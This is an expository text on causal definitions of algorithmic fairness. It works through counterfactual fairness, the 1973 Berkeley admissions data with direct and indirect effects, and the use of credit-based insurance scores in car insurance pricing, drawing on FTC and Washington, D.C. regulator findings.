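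They first prove that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, assuming that people's background factors are unrelated to their group. This assumption holds for the red cars but not for the clinic's records. In those records, the symptom rule is counterfactually fair but gives positive predictions to 74% of one group and 26% of the other.

To prove the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define each person's background factor as the predictor's own output. Changing someone's group does not change their background factors, so under this definition it does not change the prediction either. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects this argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause,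 and it does not show how a person's features would change in another group.

Silva's counterexample can be adapted to the red car example. Suppose upbringing affects aggression, so each driver would have had aggression U₀ if raised in group 0 and U₁ if raised in group 1. U₀ and U₁ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. As before, the colour score X is A plus the driver's actual aggression, so the rule X − A recovers that aggression perfectly. The rule satisfies demographic parity for every value of ρ.

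The driver in group 1 with a colour score of 1.5 gets a prediction of 0.5. The table shows what the rule would have predicted if the same driver had grown up in group 0.

| Correlation ρ | Average prediction in group 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule is counterfactually fair only when ρ is 1. The earlier version of the example assumed ρ = 1 by giving each driver the same U in every group. Each driver grows up in only one group, so every value of ρ produces the same records. Even randomly assigning babies to groups would not reveal ρ.

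Silva's argument is stronger. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once a causal model has been specified, and that their result applies when they can choose the model themselves. Their result therefore shows only that the predictor is fair under some causal model, which does little to help someone who wants to know whether it is fair in the real world. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result.

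The difference matters because demographic parity allows arbitrary choices within a group. In an example from *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a university satisfies demographic parity by admitting women who faced few barriers and rejecting those who faced more.

### What data can and cannot settle

Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that equal rates imply little about counterfactual fairness, even when every variable is binary. Suppose a lender approves exactly the people with steady jobs, and half of each group has one. If the same people would have steady jobs whichever group they belonged to, the lender's rule is counterfactually fair. If instead half of all people would have one only in group 0, and the other half only in group 1, everyone's decision would change with their group. Both possibilities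 give the same approval rates, and so does any mixture of them.

Kusner and colleagues reject a fairness test based only on average effects because it could miss strong discrimination against half of the population and in favour of the other half. They concede that the equations behind a counterfactual are generally impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable. Someone has to supply these equations from knowledge of the subject, and people may disagree about them. Álvarez (2026) points out in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two people with different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same predictor.

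Counterfactuals about what a decision-maker sees are easier to test than counterfactuals about an applicant's childhood, which an experimenter can't change. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes experiments that change the value one part of a system receives while other parts receive the original. For instance, an experimenter could change the name a recruiter sees on an application without changing the applicant's education.

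Data can also narrow the possibilities. If the lender approves 90% of each group, at most 10% of people would be refused in group 0 and at most 10% in group 1. At least 80% would therefore be approved whichever group they were in, so the decision would depend on group for at most 20%. At an approval rate of 50%, the bounds on that share run from 0% to 100%, which is useless. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds of this kind for more complicated cases.

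Most causal models in the counterfactual fairness literature assume that background factors are unrelated to the protected attribute. For law-school applicants, this means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have had the same grades and exam scores as the women who applied. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, find this implausible, since some of those men might never have applied had they been born female. A predictor built on such a model may then guarantee only demographic parity among applicants.

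They found a contradiction in Adult, a widely used dataset of American incomes. Women were 47.5% as likely as men to be in it. If the usual kind of model were correct, a woman, whatever her features, would be 47.5% as likely to be included as she would have been as a man, so her chance of inclusion could not exceed 47.5%. But the dataset includes everyone in the underlying census data who meets certain conditions, such as earning more than $100 a year. Women who meet them are certain to be included, so no model of the usual kind can be right about the counterfactuals.

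How people enter a dataset can also hide the disadvantage that the method is meant to correct. Suppose a disability lowers the exam score of everyone who has it by 10 points, and disabled people apply to law school only if they would otherwise have scored well above average. Applicants with and without the disability might then have the same average score. A causal model fitted to applicants would estimate that the disability has no effect and make no adjustment for it. Fawkes and colleagues raise a similar case as an objection to counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that a developer who knows that the disability lowers scores can build this into the model, which will then rank a disabled applicant at least as high as another applicant with the same score. This answers the objection to the definition, but the developer still needs outside evidence to set the size of the adjustment.

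### What the constraint costs

Counterfactual fairness can be very restrictive even when the causal model is correct. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually fair predictor that uses only the features, and not the protected attribute, must ignore every feature that the attribute affects. If the attribute affects all of them, the predictor must give everyone the same prediction.

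Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, studied college admissions under several causal definitions of fairness. They found that a college that follows one of these definitions will almost always admit a class that is less diverse and earns fewer degrees than another class it could have admitted. One prominent definition requires admitting every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Their comparison assumes the college can openly use race to pursue diversity, which the law may forbid. Some definitions are less strict because they let a protected attribute influence decisions through paths that people judge acceptable, as in the Berkeley admissions case discussed next.

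The constraint can also understate real risks. In the version of the red-car example with worse roads, the fair rule predicts, on average, 0.25 too few accidents for group 1 and 0.25 too many for group 0. Silva raises the same problem for a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A fair prediction does not make the owner's loan easier to repay, and the owner could end up in debt. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of such failures with the borrower and the bank.

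## Graduate admissions at Berkeley: which causal paths are acceptable

Counterfactual fairness forbids a protected attribute from affecting a decision through any causal path. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example of why someone might want a weaker rule. For the autumn of 1973, the university admitted 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. W. O'Connell investigated whether discrimination explained the gap. They found that few of the university's 101 departments treated men and women significantly differently, and that those departments favoured women about as often as men. After allowing for how hard each department was to get into, they found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

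The six largest departments received over a third of the applications. Their figures come from the textbook extract by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*

| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
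| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, yet their overall rate was about 14 percentage points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to one of them. Most women applied to departments that rejected about two thirds of applicants or more.

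### Splitting the gap into parts

We cannot tell from the overall gap alone how it arose. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe two imaginary universities where the admission rate is 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. At the first, science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments admit 10%, whatever their sex, but 70% of men apply to science and only 50% of women do. The second admits 24% of men and 10% of women, regardless of department.

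A causal graph for Berkeley has these arrows:

Sex → department → admission

Sex → admission

Department ← qualifications → admission

The arrow from sex straight to admission is the direct effect. The path through department is an indirect effect, and department is an intermediate variable, or mediator. Sex could also affect qualifications, for example through schooling, which would add another indirect path. Part of a gap can also be spurious if the protected attribute and the outcome share a common cause.

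Plečko and Bareinboim split the gap as follows:

Gap = direct effect − reversed indirect effect + spurious effect

For Berkeley, the four terms are

Gap = P(admitted | man) − P(admitted | woman)

Direct = P(admitted | do(man), but with a woman's choice of department) − P(admitted | do(woman))

Reversed indirect = P(admitted | do(man), but with a woman's choice of department) − P(admitted | do(man))

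Spurious = gap − [P(admitted | do(man)) − P(admitted | do(woman))]

The indirect effect has a minus sign because it measures the change from a man's choice of department to a woman's. The spurious part is zero here because nothing in the graph causes an applicant's sex, but it can matter in other cases. In Plečko and Bareinboim's example of a risk score used by Florida courts, race doesn't cause age, but the two are correlated in the data, and age may affect the score.

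If we leave qualifications aside for now, we can calculate the direct effect from the table. For each department, take the men's admission rate minus the women's, and weight it by the share of women who applied there:

Direct = sum over departments of [P(admitted | man, department) − P(admitted | woman, department)] × P(department | woman)

If the women had been admitted at the men's rates, their overall admission rate would have been 30.3%. Their actual rate was also 30.3%, so the direct effect is zero to the accuracy of the table. The reversed indirect effect is 30.3% − 44.5% = −14.2 points, and subtracting it from the direct effect gives the whole 14.2-point gap.

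But this split depends on whose department choices we hold fixed. Freedman and colleagues use those of all applicants together, and a third option is to use the men's.

| Choice of department held fixed | At men's admission rates | At women's admission rates | Women's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 30.3% | 30.3% | 0 points |
| All applicants' | 38.8% | 42.9% | 4 points |
| Men's | 44.5% | 51.5% | 7 points |

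The differences come mostly from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men. It received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's, so it counts for much more in the last row. Using the women's choices and using the men's answer slightly different questions, and both results are correct. The women's choices give no direct effect, while the men's give a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour and an indirect effect of 21 points against them.

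Differences between departments also cancel out in the first row's zero. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, departments C and E would have admitted about 34 more women, and the other four about 34 fewer. An average direct effect of zero therefore doesn't mean that every department ignored sex.

Plečko and Bareinboim show how looking at a narrower group can reveal such a cancellation. Their imaginary startup favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Averaged over all applicants, the direct effect is zero. But most of the women who apply are young, so women as a group are about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get a job than they would be if the company treated them as men. However, *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that finer measures are more likely to need assumptions that the data cannot supply.

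*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to Adult, the income dataset from the previous section, and the result is quite different. Women's probability of having a low income is about 19 percentage points higher than men's, and about 16 of those points are a direct effect. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through any intermediate variable in the model, so if women earn less because of something nobody recorded, that counts as direct too. The problem Fawkes and colleagues found with how people came to be in this dataset is another reason not to take the 16 points literally.

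### When qualifications are missing

The Berkeley table does not record qualifications. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that comparing men and women within a department can mislead if some other variable affects both where people apply and whether they get in.

Suppose an engineering department admits 80% of strong male applicants and 40% of average ones, and that half of its male applicants are strong. Overall, it admits 60% of the men. Suppose also that women expect to be unwelcome there, so only strong women apply, and the department admits 60% of them. The department admits men and women at the same rate, but a strong woman has a 60% chance of admission and an equally strong man has an 80% chance. Qualifications affect both the choice of department and the decision, so equal rates within the department conceal direct discrimination. For the same reason, a department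 that treats everyone alike can look biased.

According to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, later papers that used the example mostly ignored this objection. They developed a statistical test that allows for hidden common causes of department choice and admission. It uses a set of inequalities that Judea Pearl published in 1995. If sex has no direct effect, a person who would apply to department C whether male or female must get the same decision there either way. Nobody can then be both someone whom C would admit as a man and someone whom C would reject as a woman. These two groups don't overlap, so their shares of the population cannot add up to more than 100%:

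P(applies to C and gets in | man) + P(applies to C and is turned down | woman) ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes swapped and for every department. Bhadane and colleagues prove that if data satisfy all these inequalities, at least one causal model without a direct effect can explain them.

The six departments satisfy them easily. The largest sum is 26%, for department C. But the departments would have satisfied them even if C had admitted every man and no women. Only 12% of men and 32% of women applied there, so the sum would have been 44%. A model without a direct effect would fit such data only if hardly anyone would have chosen C both as a man and as a woman, which is possible but far-fetched. So when applicants are spread over many departments, passing the test is very weak evidence of fairness. Records of applicants' grades and test scores would be far more informative.

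### Which paths to allow

If sex had no direct effect on admission, whether Berkeley's admissions were fair depends on whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through the choice of department.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "resolving variable" for a variable that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if some path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, only the direct arrow counts against Berkeley. If it isn't, the path through department also counts, and so does the whole 14-point gap.

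Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint, because every path is suspect until someone justifies it. From the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. They use "proxy" more narrowly than usual, for a variable that the protected attribute influences and that the modeller decides should not affect the decision, such as a name. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy from outside never changes the distribution of its predictions:

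P(prediction | do(proxy = p)) = P(prediction | do(proxy = p′)) for all values p and p′

Deleting the proxy may not achieve this. Suppose referees unconsciously take 2 points off the reference scores of applicants with female-sounding names. A model that uses the scores but not the names will pass on the penalty. A model that also uses the names can add the 2 points back, so that changing the name has no overall effect. As in the red-car example, the model needs the sensitive information to make this correction. Any other influence of sex on the score remains, which the benevolent viewpoint allows.

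Path-specific fairness generalises these ideas by judging whole paths instead of single variables. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along paths that someone has declared unfair. Silvia Chiappa (2019) applies the idea to individuals, so that a decision about a woman is fair if it would have been the same had her sex been changed to male along the unfair paths and left unchanged along the others. Under both definitions, the direct path from sex to admission at Berkeley is usually considered unfair and the path through choice of department fair.

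No calculation can establish that the path through department is acceptable, because the same graph and table fit different accounts of how the disparity arose. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole, but that upbringing and education had steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. Someone who holds the university responsible only for its committees' decisions can accept the department path. But if the engineering departments had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised in ways that put them off, then the university itself helped to produce the pattern of applications. The arrow from department to admission is also open to question, because someone decided how many places each field would have.

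Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the observed distribution can always determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two graphs that generate identical data, only one of which contains an unresolved path. The data match only if some effects cancel exactly. This would be an odd coincidence in nature, but developers often build predictors to make effects cancel, as with the 2 points above. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes labelling variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls" that depend on the situation.

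The law makes some of these judgements. Plečko and Bareinboim link the direct effect to the American doctrine of disparate treatment, which concerns whether a similar person from another group would have fared better. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more, though an employer can defend them as necessary for the business. If the defence succeeds, the intermediate variable becomes something like a resolving variable. The causal categories match the law only loosely. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) note in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that under American employment law a decision can be unlawful if sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated it.

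### Whether sex can vary on its own

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, make the more basic objection that the Berkeley graph misdescribes what sex is. Separating direct from indirect effects requires modularity, meaning that someone could in principle change one arrow without changing the others. The graph therefore treats sex as a trait that exists independently of which subjects men and women study and causes them to choose different ones. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. On their view, sex cannot cause this association because the association partly constitutes sex as a social status.

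They explain the difference with religion. One could draw a graph in which being Catholic causes a person to attend Sunday Mass and accept the Pope's authority, and then ask what effect being Catholic has with those held fixed. Individual Catholics may skip Mass or reject the Pope's authority. But if all Catholics gave up Mass and attended Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion, yet in the graph its other effects would continue as before. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule doesn't show how water behaves with less hydrogen, because what is left is not water.

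On this view, even a perfectly measured direct effect leaves out what makes discrimination wrong. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), Hu considers experiments that send employers identical résumés under different names. If discrimination were merely an irrational reaction to an irrelevant trait, a preference for Katies over Claires would be as troubling as a preference for Gregs over Jamals. Researchers study the second preference because those names carry the history and social meaning of race. Identical résumés also may not represent equal achievements if barriers in education and work make it harder for a Black applicant to acquire a given résumé. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead want researchers to diagram what constitutes a social group, and then argue openly about which practices wrong its members.

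Defenders of causal models have mostly replied by varying something narrower. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, describe three such proposals:

- James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) vary the decision-maker's perception of race.
- Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of components and ask whether any of them causes worse treatment.
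- Naftali Weinberger (2022) varies the signals of race that a decision-maker receives.

The first and third work well for Berkeley's direct effect. Pearl imagined female applicants keeping their choice of department but changing the sex on the form to male, which requires no theory of sex. This doesn't help with the indirect effect, because changing the form cannot show which department a woman would have chosen had she been a man. That requires a counterfactual about her whole life, which is where Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest. Some components can be varied one at a time, but somebody still has to decide which components belong to sex.

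Mossé and colleagues consider all three replies inadequate, because they give up the claim that race itself causes worse treatment. They instead put race and its components at different levels of description. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson bead, we can say it did so because the bead was crimson or because it was red. Crimson is a shade of red, so changing the bead from red to blue also changes its shade. We can still say that the colour caused the peck, as long as every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect. Likewise, changing someone's race means changing some of the features that constitute it, and race causes an outcome if such a change alters the outcome.

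The researcher has to state which lower-level features make up the category. At Berkeley, if sex consists only of what the form records, changing it from female to male while leaving department alone has an average effect of zero for the women. If sex also includes the usual choice of department, changing sex also changes department, and the effect is 14 points. We got the same two answers by treating department choice as resolving or not. I think this reply shows that causal models can represent socially constructed categories. It doesn't settle which features constitute sex, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this still requires moral judgement. The strict version of their condition would also fail on the Berkeley data, since changing only the sex on the form would have quite different effects in departments A and C.

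### What the rules do to admissions

Another objection concerns what happens to applicants when a college follows the causal model, even if the model is correct. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied two families of rules. The first restricts the effect of race on decisions, and includes counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. The second compares applicants by what would happen to them if admitted. One rule in this family requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

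They simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group. Each applicant has a level of educational opportunity E, academic preparation M and a test score T:

E = 1 + noise, or 0 + noise in the disadvantaged group

M = E + noise

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + 7 × noise

Each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 60 for the larger group and 51 for the disadvantaged one. The college sees only race and the test score. The probability of graduating rises with preparation, and admission to this college also raises it somewhat. The people with a stake in admissions all value graduates. They may also value places for the disadvantaged group, to different degrees, but none of them wants less diversity.

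The college could have broken any rule in the simulation and had both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, so anyone who valued both would have preferred a different policy. The worst results came from counterfactual fairness and from a path-specific rule that barred race from affecting decisions through opportunity's effect on test scores. Both required a lottery in which every applicant had a 50% chance of admission. The college could improve on the lottery by admitting the same number from each group but choosing the applicants with the highest scores. That would produce more graduates, and the college could then give up a few of the extra graduates for greater diversity.

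Under the path-specific rule, the chance of admission for the applicant with the best chance must equal the average chance over all the scores that applicant might have had if race had been different along the forbidden path. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it equals the maximum. So if any score is possible in that counterfactual, everyone in the other group must have the same top chance. Repeating the argument from that group shows that everyone else must have it too, which is why admission becomes a lottery. If the data also included applicants' age, and race didn't affect age, the college could choose by age but still not by test score.

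The argument fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same fixed amount, because the college could then lower the cutoff for the disadvantaged group by that amount. This is like the red-car example with ρ = 1, where each driver's counterfactual is known exactly. Nilforoshan and colleagues think, surely rightly, that race affects scores in more complicated ways. The choice of forbidden path matters even more. If Berkeley forbids only the direct arrow from sex to admission, changing sex along that path leaves an applicant's department and grades unchanged. The same theorem then requires only that applicants with the same department and grades have the same chance of admission, whatever their sex.

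Their more general theorem says that these rules lead to a policy everyone would reject for "almost every" distribution of applicants, in the sense that a dart almost never lands on one exact point. It has several conditions:

- Everyone with a stake ranks the applicants within each group in the same order and agrees on which applicants are worth admitting at all. They differ only in how much they value diversity.
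- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, without large numbers of applicants tied at the same value.
- The path-specific version of the theorem needs a rule that compares applicants within at least two categories, and a counterfactual value that also varies smoothly.

Under these conditions, any policy that can't be improved has a cutoff for each group. Once the college has filled its places and equalised one admission rate across groups, the cutoffs are fixed, so a second requirement would hold only by coincidence. The theorem doesn't cover one of the weaker rules, which requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. A good policy can sometimes satisfy that rule, though not in the simulated college.

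The theorem applies to rules that hold exactly, and it doesn't measure how much a college loses by following one. The loss could be tiny in some cases, and a rule that allowed small deviations might avoid it. The theorem also assumes that people judge a policy only by the students it admits. It doesn't cover someone who believes that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race, whatever the effect on graduation rates. Nilforoshan and colleagues favour choosing policies by their consequences, which they say still requires causal reasoning, since a college has to estimate how admission would change each applicant's chance of graduating.

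## Credit scores in car insurance: must a rating factor be a cause?

American drivers with poor credit histories cost car insurers more in claims, so insurers charge them more. Nobody has established how credit history is connected with claims, whereas at Berkeley the path from sex through choice of department to admission was clear, and people disagreed about whether to accept it. Black and Hispanic drivers have lower credit scores on average than White drivers, so they pay the higher prices more often. Some critics say that insurers should have to show why a rating factor, a feature they use to set prices, is connected with claims. Insurers generally reply that a rating factor only has to predict claims.

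A credit-based insurance score condenses a person's credit report into one number. It reflects late payments, debts close to the credit limit, applications for new credit, and the age and type of accounts. Insurers use it to predict claims rather than whether a customer will pay the bill. The main public evidence on these scores is still *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. By then, every major American car insurer used the scores in some way.

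### How well the scores predict

The FTC studied about 1.4 million policies from five insurers, which together had 27% of the market. The policies were in force at some time between July 2000 and June 2001. The researchers added records of earlier claims and, for part of the sample, race and ethnicity from Social Security records.

Researchers sorted drivers into ten equal groups by credit score. Insurers paid almost twice as much per year for damage to other people's property in the lowest tenth as in the highest, and still 1.7 times as much after controls for age, driving history and other standard factors. Low scorers made more claims, but their average claim was no larger, except on comprehensive cover, which pays for theft and non-collision damage. The score is a poor guide to whether any one driver will make a claim, since even in the lowest tenth, 100 cars produced only about 12 collision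 claims a year.

The five insurers had first supplied their data for a study that industry trade associations commissioned, so an independent check was useful. The FTC found a generally similar pattern in a separate claims database that most major insurers contribute to. But in the six months after the study period, the link was much weaker for collision claims, possibly because scores become less predictive as they age.

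The scores differed greatly by race. The median African American driver was at the 23rd percentile of all scores and the median Hispanic driver at the 32nd, compared with the 52nd for Asian drivers and the 54th for non-Hispanic White drivers. Among African Americans, 26% were in the lowest tenth and 3% in the highest. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised the African American and Hispanic medians only to the 27th and 37th percentiles.

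### Why poor credit might go with claims

The FTC considered several explanations. Cautious people may both pay their bills on time and drive carefully. People short of money may drive while distracted by stress, put off repairs, or claim for small damage that others would pay for themselves. They may also share cars, so that each car covers more miles. The first two explanations correspond to these graphs:

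Credit history ← caution → claims

Credit history ← money trouble → stress → claims

In both cases, credit history and claims have a common cause, just as ice cream sales and forest fires do. Correcting a mistake that had lowered a driver's credit score would raise the score without changing how the person drives.

The FTC could test only the explanation about repairs. Neglected maintenance should matter less on newer cars, so if it explained the link, credit scores should predict costs less well for those cars. Drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers 1.81 times as much as those in the highest tenth among cars from 1992 or earlier, 1.64 times as much among cars from 1993 to 1996, and 1.68 times as much among newer cars. Maintenance may explain a little of the link, but not most of it. The explanation about small claims fits property damage poorly, because the other driver usually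 files those claims. The FTC concluded that it had too little evidence to choose between the explanations.

### Adding race to the model

Even without knowing why the score predicts claims, a researcher can test whether it is acting as a proxy for race. The researcher fits the model first without race and then with it. If the score's weight is smaller in the second model, the drop measures how much the score was acting as a proxy. Economists call the distortion in the first model omitted-variable bias.

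For a single score S and a group A, the two weights are related as follows:

weight on S without A = weight on S with A + (weight on A) × covariance of S and A / variance of S

Here is an invented example. Half of all drivers are in group 0 and half in group 1. A higher S means worse credit, and S = A + U, where U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Claims are Y = S/2 + A, so a model that includes the group gives S a weight of 0.5. The covariance of S and A is 0.25 and the variance of S is 1.25. Leaving out the group raises the weight on S to

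0.5 + 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.7

The score was therefore standing in for the group to the extent of 0.2.

The FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its models. The table shows how much insurers paid out on drivers in the lowest tenth of credit scores, as a multiple of what they paid out on those in the highest tenth.

| Type of cover | Without race, ethnicity and income | With them |
|---|---|---|
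| Injury to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

Between 78% and 92% of the extra cost remained after the controls. For damage to other people's property, the multiple for the lowest-scoring tenth rose slightly, whereas it would fall if the score were standing in for race. Scores also generally predicted claims among drivers of the same race. These results are good evidence that the scores were not mainly a substitute for race. The larger fall for comprehensive cover is harder to interpret because the FTC had no good measure of local theft rates, and race may have been standing in for them.

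The evidence about income is much weaker. The FTC knew only the median income of each driver's neighbourhood. As with the noisy thermometer, controlling for such a rough measure is not enough, so the scores could reflect personal income or wealth more than the test suggests.

The test is also difficult to run today, because insurers do not usually record race and auditors have to infer it from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines the errors this can introduce. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found a separate problem when auditors apply the test to prices instead of claims. A pricing algorithm always gives the same driver the same price, so both versions of the model are fitted to identical prices. The usual formula treats the weights from the two versions as independent, which overstates the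 uncertainty in the difference between them. In quotes from 34 Illinois insurers, the test flagged none for proxy discrimination with the usual formula and 16 with the corrected one. All the quotes were for a driver with excellent credit, so they are not evidence about credit scores.

### Predicting with the average group

If a credit score does stand in for race, an insurer could drop the score, but it would lose the score's other predictive information. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a remedy that keeps the score. The developer includes the protected attribute when fitting the model, so that the score's weight reflects what it predicts within each group. When making predictions, the developer replaces each person's value for the attribute with the population average.

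Actuaries use a similar formula for what they call a discrimination-free price. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets it out for features x and groups d:

price(x) = sum over d of [share of group d × expected claims given x and d]

In the invented credit example, the average of A is 0.5, so the remedy predicts S/2 + 0.5. In the red-car example, accidents equal X − A, where X is the colour score, and the remedy predicts X − 0.5. The table compares the remedy with three other rules.

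| Rule | Gap between groups, credit | Squared error, credit | Gap between groups, red cars | Squared error, red cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the group | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Use each driver's group | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the average group for everyone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Leave out the group and the score or colour | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.00 |

As Pope and Sydnor intended, the remedy is far more accurate than dropping the score or colour. In the credit example, it also narrows the gap, because it removes the 0.2 of weight that the score had gained as a proxy for the group.

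For the red cars, the gap widens from 0.8 to 1.0, as it did with Anthis and Veitch's averaging. The remedy subtracts 0.5 for every driver instead of the driver's own A, so the predictions reflect the whole difference in colour between the groups. The weight on colour also rises from 0.8 to 1.0, because colour predicts accidents better among drivers of the same group than among all drivers.

Pope and Sydnor's remedy therefore assumes that the remaining features are acceptable reasons for charging people different prices, even if the groups differ in them. Hardly anyone would accept car colour as such a reason in the example, since one group simply likes red, but people disagree about whether credit history is one.

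The FTC's figures suggest that the remedy would change little in practice. Using credit scores raised African American drivers' average predicted claims by 10% and Hispanic drivers' by 4.2%. When the FTC took the scores' weights from the model that included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, but left those three out of the predictions, the increases fell only to 8.9% and 3.5%. Most of the effect came from differences in scores between groups, which the remedy leaves in place.

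Designing a new score did not help much either. The FTC built one from 15 credit variables, chosen from 180 for how well they predicted claims. It built a second by including race, ethnicity and income during the selection, and 13 of the 15 variables stayed the same. It built a third using only data from non-Hispanic White drivers. The second and third scores predicted claims about as well as the first but left large differences between groups. A fourth, designed to avoid variables that predicted race, included no direct measure of late payments and predicted claims much less well.

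### Newer figures from Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C.'s insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), examined car insurance from 2019 to 2021 and released its findings in November 2024. Its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* covers policies with one driver and one car. Each driver's race was inferred from name and address. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year and White drivers $705. Adjusting for age, driving record, coverage limits and several other factors reduced the difference from $326 to $271.

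For 237,595 policies, DISB could also compare prices with the claims that insurers paid.

| Inferred race | Average price | Average claims paid | Claims per dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as White drivers, but their claims cost 2.38 times as much. On these figures, pricing in proportion to each group's claims would have widened the gap. NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, called the study's methodology flawed but said that, even with its flaws, the study did not support the idea that insurers discriminate unfairly.

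The claims data do not show that Black drivers drive worse. DISB points out that wealthier people can pay for small losses without filing a claim, more often have secure parking, and probably live near better roads. DISB also did not collect credit scores, so its data cannot show how much they contributed to the price gap. The FTC's study therefore remains the better evidence on credit scores, despite its age.

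DISB also reports that an insurance industry representative told Congress in 2023 about studies linking credit scores directly to hard braking and acceleration. If that link explains why credit scores predict claims, insurers could measure braking with a device in the car. If the measurement were exact, the score would become redundant, as ice cream sales did once the forecaster knew the temperature.

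### What insurers should have to show

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12*, which took effect in 2006, requires a risk characteristic to be related to the expected outcome but does not require the actuary to establish cause and effect. A proposed revision, *Risk Classification*, adds that the actuary should have a "rational explanation" that the relationship is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but it still does not require proof of causation. The board did not adopt the revision in 2025, according to the *ASB Annual Report 2025*.

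The practical case for allowing rating factors that are not causes is that accurate prices reduce how much low-risk drivers subsidise high-risk ones. The FTC estimated that using credit scores would lower predicted costs for 59% of customers and raise them for 41%. A strict causal test could also exclude features that few people object to, such as a driver's age, which may predict accidents mainly because it tracks experience.

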